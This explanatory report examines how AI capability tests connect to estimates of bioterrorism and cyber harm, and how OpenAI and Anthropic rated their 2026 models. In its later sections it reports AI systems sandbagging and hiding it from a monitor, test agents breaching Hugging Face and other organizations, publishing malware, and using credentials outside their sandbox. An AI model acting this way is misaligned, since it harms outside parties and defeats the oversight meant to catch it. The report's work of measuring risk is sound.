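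Adding the trial's 10 points directly to $L$ is also questionable. Participants in the trial would have three months, but Righetti estimates that only 32% of people who would spend one month on such a project would spend three. If only that 32% gained the 10 points, $L$ would rise by about three points. The right figure could be higher, because people who kept going for longer might gain more than 10 points, but the trial would not measure their gain.

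The planning threshold doesn't change any number in the model. Righetti assumed that AI would help people with the practical obstacles, but that the people it newly enabled to make a virus would be less able than those who already could. He treated the two effects as cancelling out and left $O$ unchanged, so the model can't show how much risk a pass on the planning test would add by itself.

### Where probability and deaths come apart

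Expected deaths rise sevenfold, as does the probability of an epidemic, because Righetti kept the number of deaths per epidemic the same. Dividing expected deaths by probability gives 1.33 million deaths per epidemic both before AI crosses the two thresholds (2,000 ÷ 0.15%) and after (14,000 ÷ 1.05%).

The match no longer holds if AI crosses a further threshold, virus discovery. AI crosses it by helping experts produce a design that most judges on a panel consider likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. For this scenario, Righetti raised $E$ from 20% to 30% and $D$ from 2.5 million to 10 million deaths.

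| | Baseline | Laboratory and planning thresholds | Virus discovery as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability (90% interval) | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17–14.6%) |
| Expected deaths per year (90% interval) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |
| Deaths divided by probability | 1.33 million | 1.33 million | 4.0 million |

In this model, virus discovery raises the probability of more than 10,000 deaths by only a quarter but multiplies expected deaths by 3.7. That brings the probability to about nine times the baseline and expected deaths to 26 times. A forecaster who reported only the probability would therefore miss most of the increase in expected deaths from virus discovery. A test of whether AI can help people make known viruses would not capture this increase either, because the number of people able to make one is 981,000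 in both AI scenarios.

### Medians reported as expected deaths

Multiplying the central inputs gives nearly twice the reported deaths. At baseline, 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750 deaths a year, compared with the reported 2,000. After the laboratory and planning thresholds, 1.05% of 2.5 million is about 26,000, compared with the reported 14,000.

The figures differ because the reported deaths are medians, while the 2.5 million is a mean. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each with different random inputs, and reported the middle result. For $D$, he used a 90% interval from 100,000 deaths, which he associates with Ebola, to 10 million, slightly fewer than COVID-19 caused. A lognormal distribution with that interval has a median of 1 million and a mean of 2.7 million. Multiplying 0.15% by the median gives 1,500 deaths, much closer to the reported figure.

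The model mixes means and medians elsewhere too. Righetti's estimates of how many people in each group could make a virus and overcome the practical obstacles add up to 171,000, but the stated total is 89,000. The group figures are close to the means of their intervals, while the total appears to be a median.

Expected harm is a mean, so the medians understate it. Righetti doesn't report the means, but fitting a lognormal distribution to each reported median and the width of its interval gives rough estimates of them.

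| | Reported median | Approximate mean |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Laboratory and planning thresholds | 14,000 | 58,000 |
| Virus discovery as well | 52,000 | 210,000 |

On this estimate, the first two thresholds add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. About half of each mean comes from the 5% of simulations with the most deaths, so the means depend heavily on inputs that Righetti considers unlikely. The mean is still the right measure of expected harm for a reader who accepts the intervals. If those inputs seem impossible, the intervals should be narrower, which would bring the mean closer to the median.

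The proportional increase is more reliable than the absolute one. The approximate mean also rises about sevenfold, because the distributions before and after have about the same width.

Even these means may leave out some of the most extreme outcomes. Righetti compared data on past epidemics and found an average toll of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths in most sources, but the average fell to between 400,000 and 1.1 million when he excluded epidemics that killed more than 100 million people. A large share of the average therefore comes from disasters well above the top of his interval for $D$.

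### What the reviewers thought

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and gave their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1% (90% interval 0.01% to 1%) before the laboratory and planning thresholds to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) after them. Their median estimate of expected deaths a year rose from 2,000 (100 to 68,000) to 8,000 (550 to 250,000), an increase half the size of Righetti's.

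The experts alone differed more from Righetti. Their median for deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, although their median probability tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. These are medians of separate answers, so they needn't be consistent. With virus discovery, the experts' median was 68,000 deaths, higher than Righetti's 52,000. They were less worried than he was about AI helping more people make known viruses, but at least as worried about AI making the viruses deadlier.

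Righetti takes the broadly similar medians as support for his estimates, but the support is fairly weak because the reviewers had read his draft, including his numbers, before giving their own. He acknowledges that this may have anchored them. Individual reviewers also disagreed so much that some of their 90% intervals for the same input did not overlap.

The web summary of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives different figures from the full report. It gives the author's estimate as a rise in probability from 0.1% to 0.6%, which matches the reviewers' medians in the full report. It puts the result at about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion.

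### How SaferAI connects benchmarks to losses

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, starts from benchmarks that developers already run, whereas Righetti started from the result of an imaginary trial. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes SaferAI's method, and Murray and colleagues applied it to cyberattacks.

The modellers begin by choosing scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and type of attack. Murray and colleagues narrowed about 560 possible combinations for cyberattacks to nine by removing those that were unrealistic, rare or too similar to others, and those in which they expected AI to make little difference. The nine range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Two pairs differ only in the size of the target, to show whether AI lets attackers take on larger organisations.

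For each scenario, the modellers estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. They split the chance of success into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, and assume that an attack succeeds only if every included step succeeds. They then estimate all these numbers for a world without useful AI, mostly from data on past incidents.

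To account for AI, Murray and colleagues choose a benchmark for each number in the risk model and rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty. They considered 24 cyber benchmarks and used two, Cybench and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities that a model must detect, exploit or patch. As in the Cybench pilot, experts then estimate what the number would be if a given task were the hardest an AI system could solve. Unlike in the pilot, solving a task means succeeding more than nine times in ten. The experts also give the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them.

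Finally, a simulation draws values from these estimates thousands of times and multiplies them. Each draw uses only one expert's estimates, so that different experts' assumptions aren't mixed. This produces a distribution of yearly losses for each level of benchmark performance, which could support a claim such as 90% confidence that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year if a model scores above a certain level.

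SaferAI also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice wrong numbers. It gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to check, after falsifying three of them and their rationales. He objected to all three. This is some evidence that expert review can catch large errors in the baseline, but the test involved only one reviewer and doesn't show whether experts can estimate the effect of AI.

### Results from nine cyber models

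In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found higher expected losses with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. Expected losses were much higher still for a system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. Of the 14 tactics, AI helped most with gaining initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

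Most of these results depend on estimates from language models simulating experts. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. The simulated experts supplied the estimates for the other scenarios, and one human checked those for implausible values. Where both groups made estimates, their probabilities roughly agreed, but the simulated experts gave smaller estimates of how much AI would increase the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Their estimates of total risk were therefore lower, and the gap was wider for more capable AI. Their estimates also had less uncertainty than the humans' estimates.

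If the human experts were right, the estimated losses in the other eight scenarios are probably too low. But the human experts may have been wrong. The simulated experts were more doubtful than they were that solving Cybench's puzzles would translate into real attacks, and the human experts in the earlier Cybench pilot also disagreed about this. The simulated experts' estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between the two benchmarks, but this consistency doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

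Another weakness is that neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although several scenarios involve phishing or other social engineering. Murray and colleagues had to assume that a system that does better on technical tasks would also be better at social engineering. Their risk estimate would therefore be too low for a system that is technically weak but unusually persuasive.

The simulation may also understate large losses. It represents quantities such as damage with a bounded distribution whose mean is $(a + 4m + b)/6$, where $m$ is the most likely value and $a$ and $b$ are the lower and upper bounds. If the most likely damage is $5 million and the bounds are $1 million and $100 million, the mean is about $20 million. Raising only the upper bound, to $1 billion, increases the mean to about $170 million. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that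 the method probably underestimates risk when losses have a fat tail, and recommends modelling the tail separately.

The simulation doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers either, although easier attacks should attract more people. For example, suppose the number of attackers is equally likely to be 100 or 300, and each attacker's chance of success is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. If the two are independent, the average number of successes is 40. If the higher number of attackers always comes with the higher chance of success, the average is 50.

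Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see where they disagree. Cyber models are easier to check than models of epidemics, because attacks happen often enough to test predictions. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stayed flat, the modellers would know something was wrong.

### From a tolerated loss to a pass mark

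A government or developer can also use a risk model in reverse, by deciding how much harm to accept and then working out the test result at which an AI model would reach that limit.

Suppose a government will accept no more than 1,000 extra expected deaths a year from lone actors. In Righetti's model, 10 percentage points of uplift add 12,000 deaths. If deaths rise in proportion to uplift, the limit corresponds to about 0.8 points. The number of people that a trial would need in each group to detect a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ is approximately

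$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 5% of people succeed without AI and 5.8% succeed with it, $n$ is about 12,500, roughly 160 times the size of each group in the Active Site trial. If only 1% succeeded without AI, as Righetti assumes for graduates, $n$ would be about 3,400, still far more than in any laboratory trial so far.

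The pass mark depends strongly on which estimate of the extra deaths the government uses.

| Source of the estimate | Extra deaths a year from 10 points of uplift | Uplift that adds 1,000 deaths | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate means from Righetti's model | 50,000 | 0.2 points | 190,000 |
| Righetti's medians | 12,000 | 0.8 points | 12,500 |
| Medians of all 11 reviewers | 6,000 | 1.7 points | 3,000 |
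| Righetti's model, changing only graduates' success | 3,800 | 2.6 points | 1,400 |
| Medians of the six experts | 2,000 | 5 points | 430 |

The same limit on deaths can therefore justify pass marks that differ by a factor of 25. The pass mark also depends on the assumption that deaths rise in proportion to uplift. If uplift increases both the chance of success and the number of people who try, the first few points add fewer deaths than later ones. Under Righetti's assumptions, 1,000 deaths would then correspond to about 1.3 points of uplift instead of 0.8.

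Detecting an uplift of 10 points, his own threshold, from a 5% base would take about 140 people per group, so a somewhat larger version of the Active Site trial could do it. In that trial, the 95% interval for the difference in completing the core tasks runs from about −9 to +6 points. The influenza protocol is harder than those tasks, but if they were equivalent, the result would suggest that the AI systems of mid-2025 had not crossed the 10-point threshold. It would still allow an uplift of 6 points, or about 7,000 extra deaths a year at Righetti's rate, which is well above the 1,000-death limit.

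The limit might also have to be lower than 1,000 deaths. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that a modelled scenario represents a broader category of threats, so the modeller has to convert a limit on the whole category into one for the scenario. If the government's limit of 1,000 deaths covered all biological misuse of AI, and lone actors accounted for a fifth of those deaths, the limit for lone actors would be 200 deaths, or less than 0.2 points of uplift.

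With SaferAI's cyber risk models, the pass mark would be the difficulty of a task. Suppose, with invented figures, that expected losses are $200 million a year if the hardest task an AI system can solve takes the fastest human team one hour, and $600 million if it takes them four hours. If losses rise in a straight line between those points, a limit of $400 million a year would put the pass mark at two and a half hours. Testing an AI system against this mark would cost much less than running a trial, but the uncertainty would be in the experts' estimates of losses instead of in the test.

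### Whether risk or capability should decide

A pass mark that can vary by a factor of 25 illustrates why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds but not to determine them alone. They also warn that a strict limit on estimated risk would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. In Righetti's model, a company could lower its estimate without making an arithmetical error by reporting medians instead of means, or by leaving out AI's effect on how many people try, and it could defend either choice.

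A capability threshold is harder to manipulate in this way, because an outside group can repeat the test. It also stays the same when experts change their minds about how many people want to start an epidemic.

The argument for risk models is that a capability threshold has no clear justification without a risk estimate. Murray and colleagues argue that developers who measure only capability can't know how much their safeguards reduce risk or whether they are sufficient. A risk model can at least give a provisional answer, which a capability test score can't. For example, if an AI system would add 12,000 deaths a year without safeguards and the limit is 1,000, the safeguards must prevent about 92% of the added deaths.

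Koessler and colleagues give further reasons for setting risk thresholds. A company that has stated a limit in advance will find it harder to relax that limit once it has an attractive product. Applying the same limit to different threats also directs safety spending to where it reduces the most harm. They consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set such limits, since doing so means weighing the benefits of AI against harm to the public.

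A risk threshold needs to specify the probability of harm as well as its severity. Righetti argues that his scenarios meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But every epidemic in his model kills at least 10,000 people, so even the baseline contains events that meet the definition. Because the definition doesn't state how likely the harm must be, it applies equally to a yearly probability of 0.15% and one of 1.05%.

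Developers that rely on capability thresholds still need risk estimates. A developer that adds safeguards only at 10 points of uplift accepts the harm from 9 points, which by the estimates in the table could be 1,800 to 45,000 deaths a year. Even the low end exceeds the 1,000-death limit. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether the threshold should be 1 point or 2, but they are good enough to show that 10 points is too lenient for a government with that limit.

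Limiting the proportional increase in risk can reduce the uncertainty. If the limit were a doubling of the yearly probability, the pass mark would be 1.7 points using Righetti's medians, 2 using the medians of all the reviewers and 5 using those of the experts. Most of the uncertainty about deaths per epidemic would no longer matter, because $D$ doesn't affect the probability. But a doubling may be trivial from a tiny baseline and unacceptable from a large one, so someone still has to estimate the baseline and decide how much harm is tolerable.

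A limit is harder to apply when it is so strict that no practical trial can show whether a model meets it. Developers could raise the limit to a level they can measure, but it would then reflect the size of the trial rather than the harm people had agreed to accept. Adding safeguards would be more consistent with the original limit, unless evidence that takes less work to gather, such as the model failing a much easier test despite strong elicitation, makes meaningful uplift unlikely. This approach would sometimes restrict a harmless model. How much that matters depends on how much the safeguards burden legitimate users, which neither Righetti's model nor SaferAI's includes.

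## What happened when released models passed the tests

Developers explain their decisions about safeguards in system cards, which describe a model's tests and how the developer interpreted them. Readers can use these cards to see how much pass rates influenced the decisions and to compare the decisions with the harm that followed.

### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability thresholds for each kind of risk, High and Critical. In July 2025, the company treated ChatGPT agent, which could use websites and run code, as High in biology. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that either model had reached the threshold, but applied the safeguards as a precaution.

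OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra. It rates a model High in biology if the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with an "indicative threshold" based on human experts' scores.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
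| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests and should be treated as High. It counted refusals as correct, to get an upper limit on what the model could do. If refusals are counted as wrong, Astra passes only two tests. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out. By that method Astra would score about 86% on tacit knowledge (63.3 ÷ 73.3), so three is a reasonable count.

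Counting refusals as correct makes a model that refuses more often appear more dangerous, and a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes most of the large jump in some of Astra's scores to its safety training, not to greater capability.

OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are saturated or close to it. Astra passed one of the other two tests and failed the other. OpenAI doesn't state in the system card how many tests a model must pass to be rated High, and says that laboratory uplift studies may eventually change the conclusion. The rating was therefore a judgement about mixed evidence. It was defensible because a mistaken High rating mainly inconveniences legitimate users, which is less serious than the risk of leaving a dangerous model unprotected.

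The Critical threshold in biology concerns experts who want to create a new threat. Astra did not pass any of the four current tests, in which a model has to predict the results of biology experiments. OpenAI set the pass marks for three of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that this was difficult.

A low score is also less reassuring if a model can deliberately underperform without anyone noticing. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught it on fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this without being told to. The experiment tested whether Astra could hide underperformance, so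 it is not evidence that Astra held back on the biology tests.

### The Critical rating in cybersecurity

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had reported that Astra did reach the threshold, the first such finding for any of the company's models.

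A model meets the threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened (well-protected) critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI gave this result limited weight because some of the flaws might have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it had been assigned and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI then built a test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it.

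OpenAI's experts also set Astra to attack a browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but gave no advice. Astra developed working attacks on both. The browser attack took 29 hours on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours on the official release.

OpenAI also published a more cautious result from Irregular. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two findings may be compatible, because OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without the public internet. OpenAI's experts and Irregular may also define "hardened" differently.

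Still, the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI described successful attacks on only two, so someone had to judge that two were enough to infer many. The 100% score on ExploitBench was not evidence for that inference, because the benchmark gives the model the flaws, while the threshold requires the model to find them.

OpenAI then delayed parts of Astra's development, tightened security around copies of the model, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. It also added automatic monitoring that can stop a task. When OpenAI tested ways to get around the models' refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after judging that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard with no stated probability or size of loss.

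### Anthropic's line between known and novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, while CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic (2026) rated Opus 5.5 as CB-1 because it is about as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively" treated as CB-1. In its public summary for one of those models, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold.

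For CB-2, Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1. The CB-2 finding was decided by expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities. The experts found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature, and made errors that users outside the field didn't notice. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, also describes that model's CB-2 finding as dependent on evaluations that require a lot of human work.

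A model that falls below CB-2 can still add risk when experts use it. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed it below the threshold. Anthropic sets the threshold at a model that could replace scarce human expertise, which is a higher bar.

The safeguards don't follow the thresholds exactly either. Anthropic rates both Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, yet it gave only Opus 5.5 its broader biology safeguards, which also restrict some legitimate research. It considered Sonnet 5.5 much weaker at the skills needed for novel weapons. It was sensible to take this difference into account, since a yes-or-no threshold doesn't show it.

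Anthropic made the same CB-2 decision about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes results from a trial in which expert teams worked with the model. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees with the decision but wants to know what number would have changed it.

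That complaint is fair, because the time saved nearly doubled and readers can't tell whether another doubling would matter. But a model could reach a pass mark for time saved by quickly producing plans that don't work.

Anthropic comes closer to using a number for AI research. On a test of real engineering problems, Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would reach 85%. Anthropic also looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress because of AI. According to thezvi, METR estimated in November that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. The estimate concerned a newer internal model, but thezvi argues that, given this estimate, Anthropic can't confidently say Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold.

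The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and the automation of AI research. A finding of "not crossed" from early 2026 may therefore refer to a different threshold than the same finding in September.

Two other decisions did not depend on a capability score. In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models cause catastrophic harm by acting in unintended ways. The estimate went from very low to low because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made the company less certain. Later, the company moved the training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that chief executive Dario Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay.

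### An assessment of twelve safety frameworks

Outsiders could check these judgements if companies had published how much harm they would accept. In December 2025, SaferAI looked for such limits, which it calls risk tolerances, in the safety policies of 12 companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that all 12 scored below 25% on this part of the assessment. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

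Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the industry's best practice on every criterion would score 54%. It would score 75% on governance but 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which connects test results to risk and was the lowest of the four areas assessed. Companies therefore have less to learn from one another about setting pass marks than about governance.

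SaferAI argues that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but in a way that outsiders can't examine. In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, organisations set the criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before they analyse the risk.

The scores are low partly because SaferAI set a demanding standard, taking many of its criteria from aviation and nuclear power, which have decades of experience with accidents. It also assessed companies' written policies, and a company may make careful decisions that its policy doesn't describe. Several of the policies have changed since. But in explaining their 2026 decisions, OpenAI and Anthropic still didn't tie a rating of High or CB-1 to any stated number of deaths or dollars.

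### Breaches and misuse on record

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cyber test called ExploitGym. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach.

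Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that one of them, Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

In these breaches, the agents did the damage while being tested, and no malicious user was involved. The breaches therefore don't fit the formula for expected harm from misuse, which starts with the number of people who want to cause harm. They are good evidence that capable models can get into real systems, but they tell us little about how much harm released models cause, because users of those models face different safeguards and give them different tasks.

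A more capable model can also be less likely to break out of its limits. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard tasks with a tempting target outside them, similar to the situation before the Hugging Face breach. Without safeguards, Sol tried to reach the target in 56% of tests and Astra in none, although Astra is the more capable attacker.

Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside its permitted environment in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Over the same period, the models got better at finding software flaws.

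Both companies had trained their newer models to respect such limits, so the improvement is plausible. It may still overstate how well the models behave in ordinary use, because Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than earlier Claude models did, except for Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards.

People have misused released models too. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. In November 2025, it reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. Both cases came before OpenAI had rated any model High in cybersecurity, so models without that rating could already contribute to harm. The thresholds are meant for more severe harm, so these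 cases don't show that they were wrong.

In biology, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes a September 2026 case in which Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That wording doesn't show whether the scientists intended harm. Even if they did, the CB-1 threshold covers people with basic technical backgrounds, not scientists.

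The cases provide counts of agents, organizations and systems, and some ransom demands, but none of these measures losses. A ransom demand may go unpaid, and a victim who pays nothing may still spend heavily on repairs. OpenAI's account in *Path to Astra* gives no figure for what the breach cost Hugging Face. The cases provide no annual loss figures to compare with the rise in pass rates.

### Few events, more use and better detection

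Even a complete list of serious incidents would be short. Suppose there is one incident in the first year and four in the second. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a split at least this uneven would happen about 38% of the time. An analyst would need about 70 incidents over the two years to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate. Estimating the average loss per incident would take many more, since a few extreme events can account for most of the total.

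The number of incidents also depends on how much people use the models and how well developers detect problems. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of the best model | 40% | 80% |
| Hours of work by AI agents | 1 million | 10 million |
| Actual incidents | 10 | 50 |
| Share detected and reported | 20% | 80% |
| Recorded incidents | 2 | 40 |

Over the two years, recorded incidents rise 20-fold and actual incidents fivefold, while incidents per hour of use fall by half. Someone could cite the recorded count to argue that more capable models are much more dangerous, or the hourly rate to argue that they are safer. The fivefold rise is the relevant figure for expected harm per year, but it comes from heavier use rather than the higher pass rate.

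OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, so it should catch behaviour it would have missed in earlier models. Disclosure also comes late. Anthropic's July announcement covered tests from April onwards, so a count made in June would have left those breaches out.

### When safeguards reverse the ranking

Safeguards also distort the record, because developers add them to the models that pass. In an invented example, model A passes and its developer adds strong safeguards, while model B fails and gets none.

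| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks solved | 80% | 30% |
| Attempts at misuse per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of attempts that get past safeguards | 2% | 100% |
| Chance that an attempt with the model's help succeeds | 10% | 3% |
| Successful attacks per year | 2 | 30 |
| Successful attacks if neither model had safeguards | 100 | 30 |

Model B causes 15 times as many successful attacks as model A, even though model A would be much more dangerous without its safeguards. An analyst comparing pass rates with recorded harm would find that the higher score goes with less harm. The test is still useful, because it is the reason model A has safeguards. Removing them would add 98 attacks a year.

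Attackers may also switch models. If everyone blocked by model A's safeguards switched to model B, model B would account for about 59 successful attacks instead of 30. Model A's safeguards would then prevent about 69 attacks a year instead of 98, and model B's record would look even worse by comparison.

One way around the problem is to compare the same model under different safeguards. Anthropic sells one model under two names. Claude Fable is available to the public and blocks most biology research and high-risk cyber tasks, while Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and goes mainly to vetted users. The two have the same underlying capability, so that can't explain a difference in harm. But the difference could be due to the users rather than the safeguards, since Anthropic chooses who gets Mythos.

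Changes to a single model's safeguards may be more informative. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). This would not have changed Fable 5's pass rates on capability tests, so a rise in misuse would suggest that the looser safeguards were responsible. However, Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless requests and kept its restrictions on areas such as virology, so if it succeeded, misuse would not have changed.

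The same adjustment shows why blocked requests are a poor measure of attempted misuse. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are just as robust. If so, blocks fell without any change in how many people wanted to cause harm.

Researchers could also compare models just below a pass mark with models just above it, which have similar capabilities but different safeguards. This would require a consistent pass mark and many more models than developers have released. Precautionary ratings make the comparison harder, because a developer may restrict a model that hasn't clearly passed.

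### Data on exposure, near misses and losses

Better records would let researchers estimate the parts of expected harm separately.

| What to estimate | Data that would help |
|---|---|
| People who try to cause harm, and how often | Confirmed attempts at misuse for each model, with repeat attempts by the same person linked |
| Share of attempts that get usable help | Audits of random samples of use, including requests that the safeguards allowed |
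| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Outcomes of failed attacks as well as successful ones, with and without AI |
| Harm from a success | Deaths, injuries and costs to victims, including the cost of recovery |

Each record should also give the model, the safeguards in place, and the dates of the event and its discovery. Data on total use would let researchers calculate how often events occur, and data on the share of use that developers monitor would help them correct for better detection.

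Near misses would be especially useful because there are more of them. If one attempt in 100 gets past the last safeguard, by the time 70 attacks have caused harm, about 7,000 attempts will have come close. Researchers could detect a doubling in attempts long before they could detect a doubling in harm. To predict harm from near misses, they would also need to know whether the share of attempts that get through was staying the same. For the blocked scientists, for example, it would help to know what they had learned from Claude before Anthropic stopped them and whether they continued with another tool.

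No single organization has all of this information. Developers know how people use their models, while victims, insurers and police know more about the losses. Developers also have a reason not to report embarrassing incidents. Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators the kind of access to AI companies that employees have. Those evaluators could check how many attempts and near misses a company had found.

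A few years of such data might be enough to tell whether losses from cyberattacks rise with capability, after adjusting for usage and safeguards. Engineered epidemics are far rarer, so researchers would have to rely on near misses and on trials of harmless tasks.
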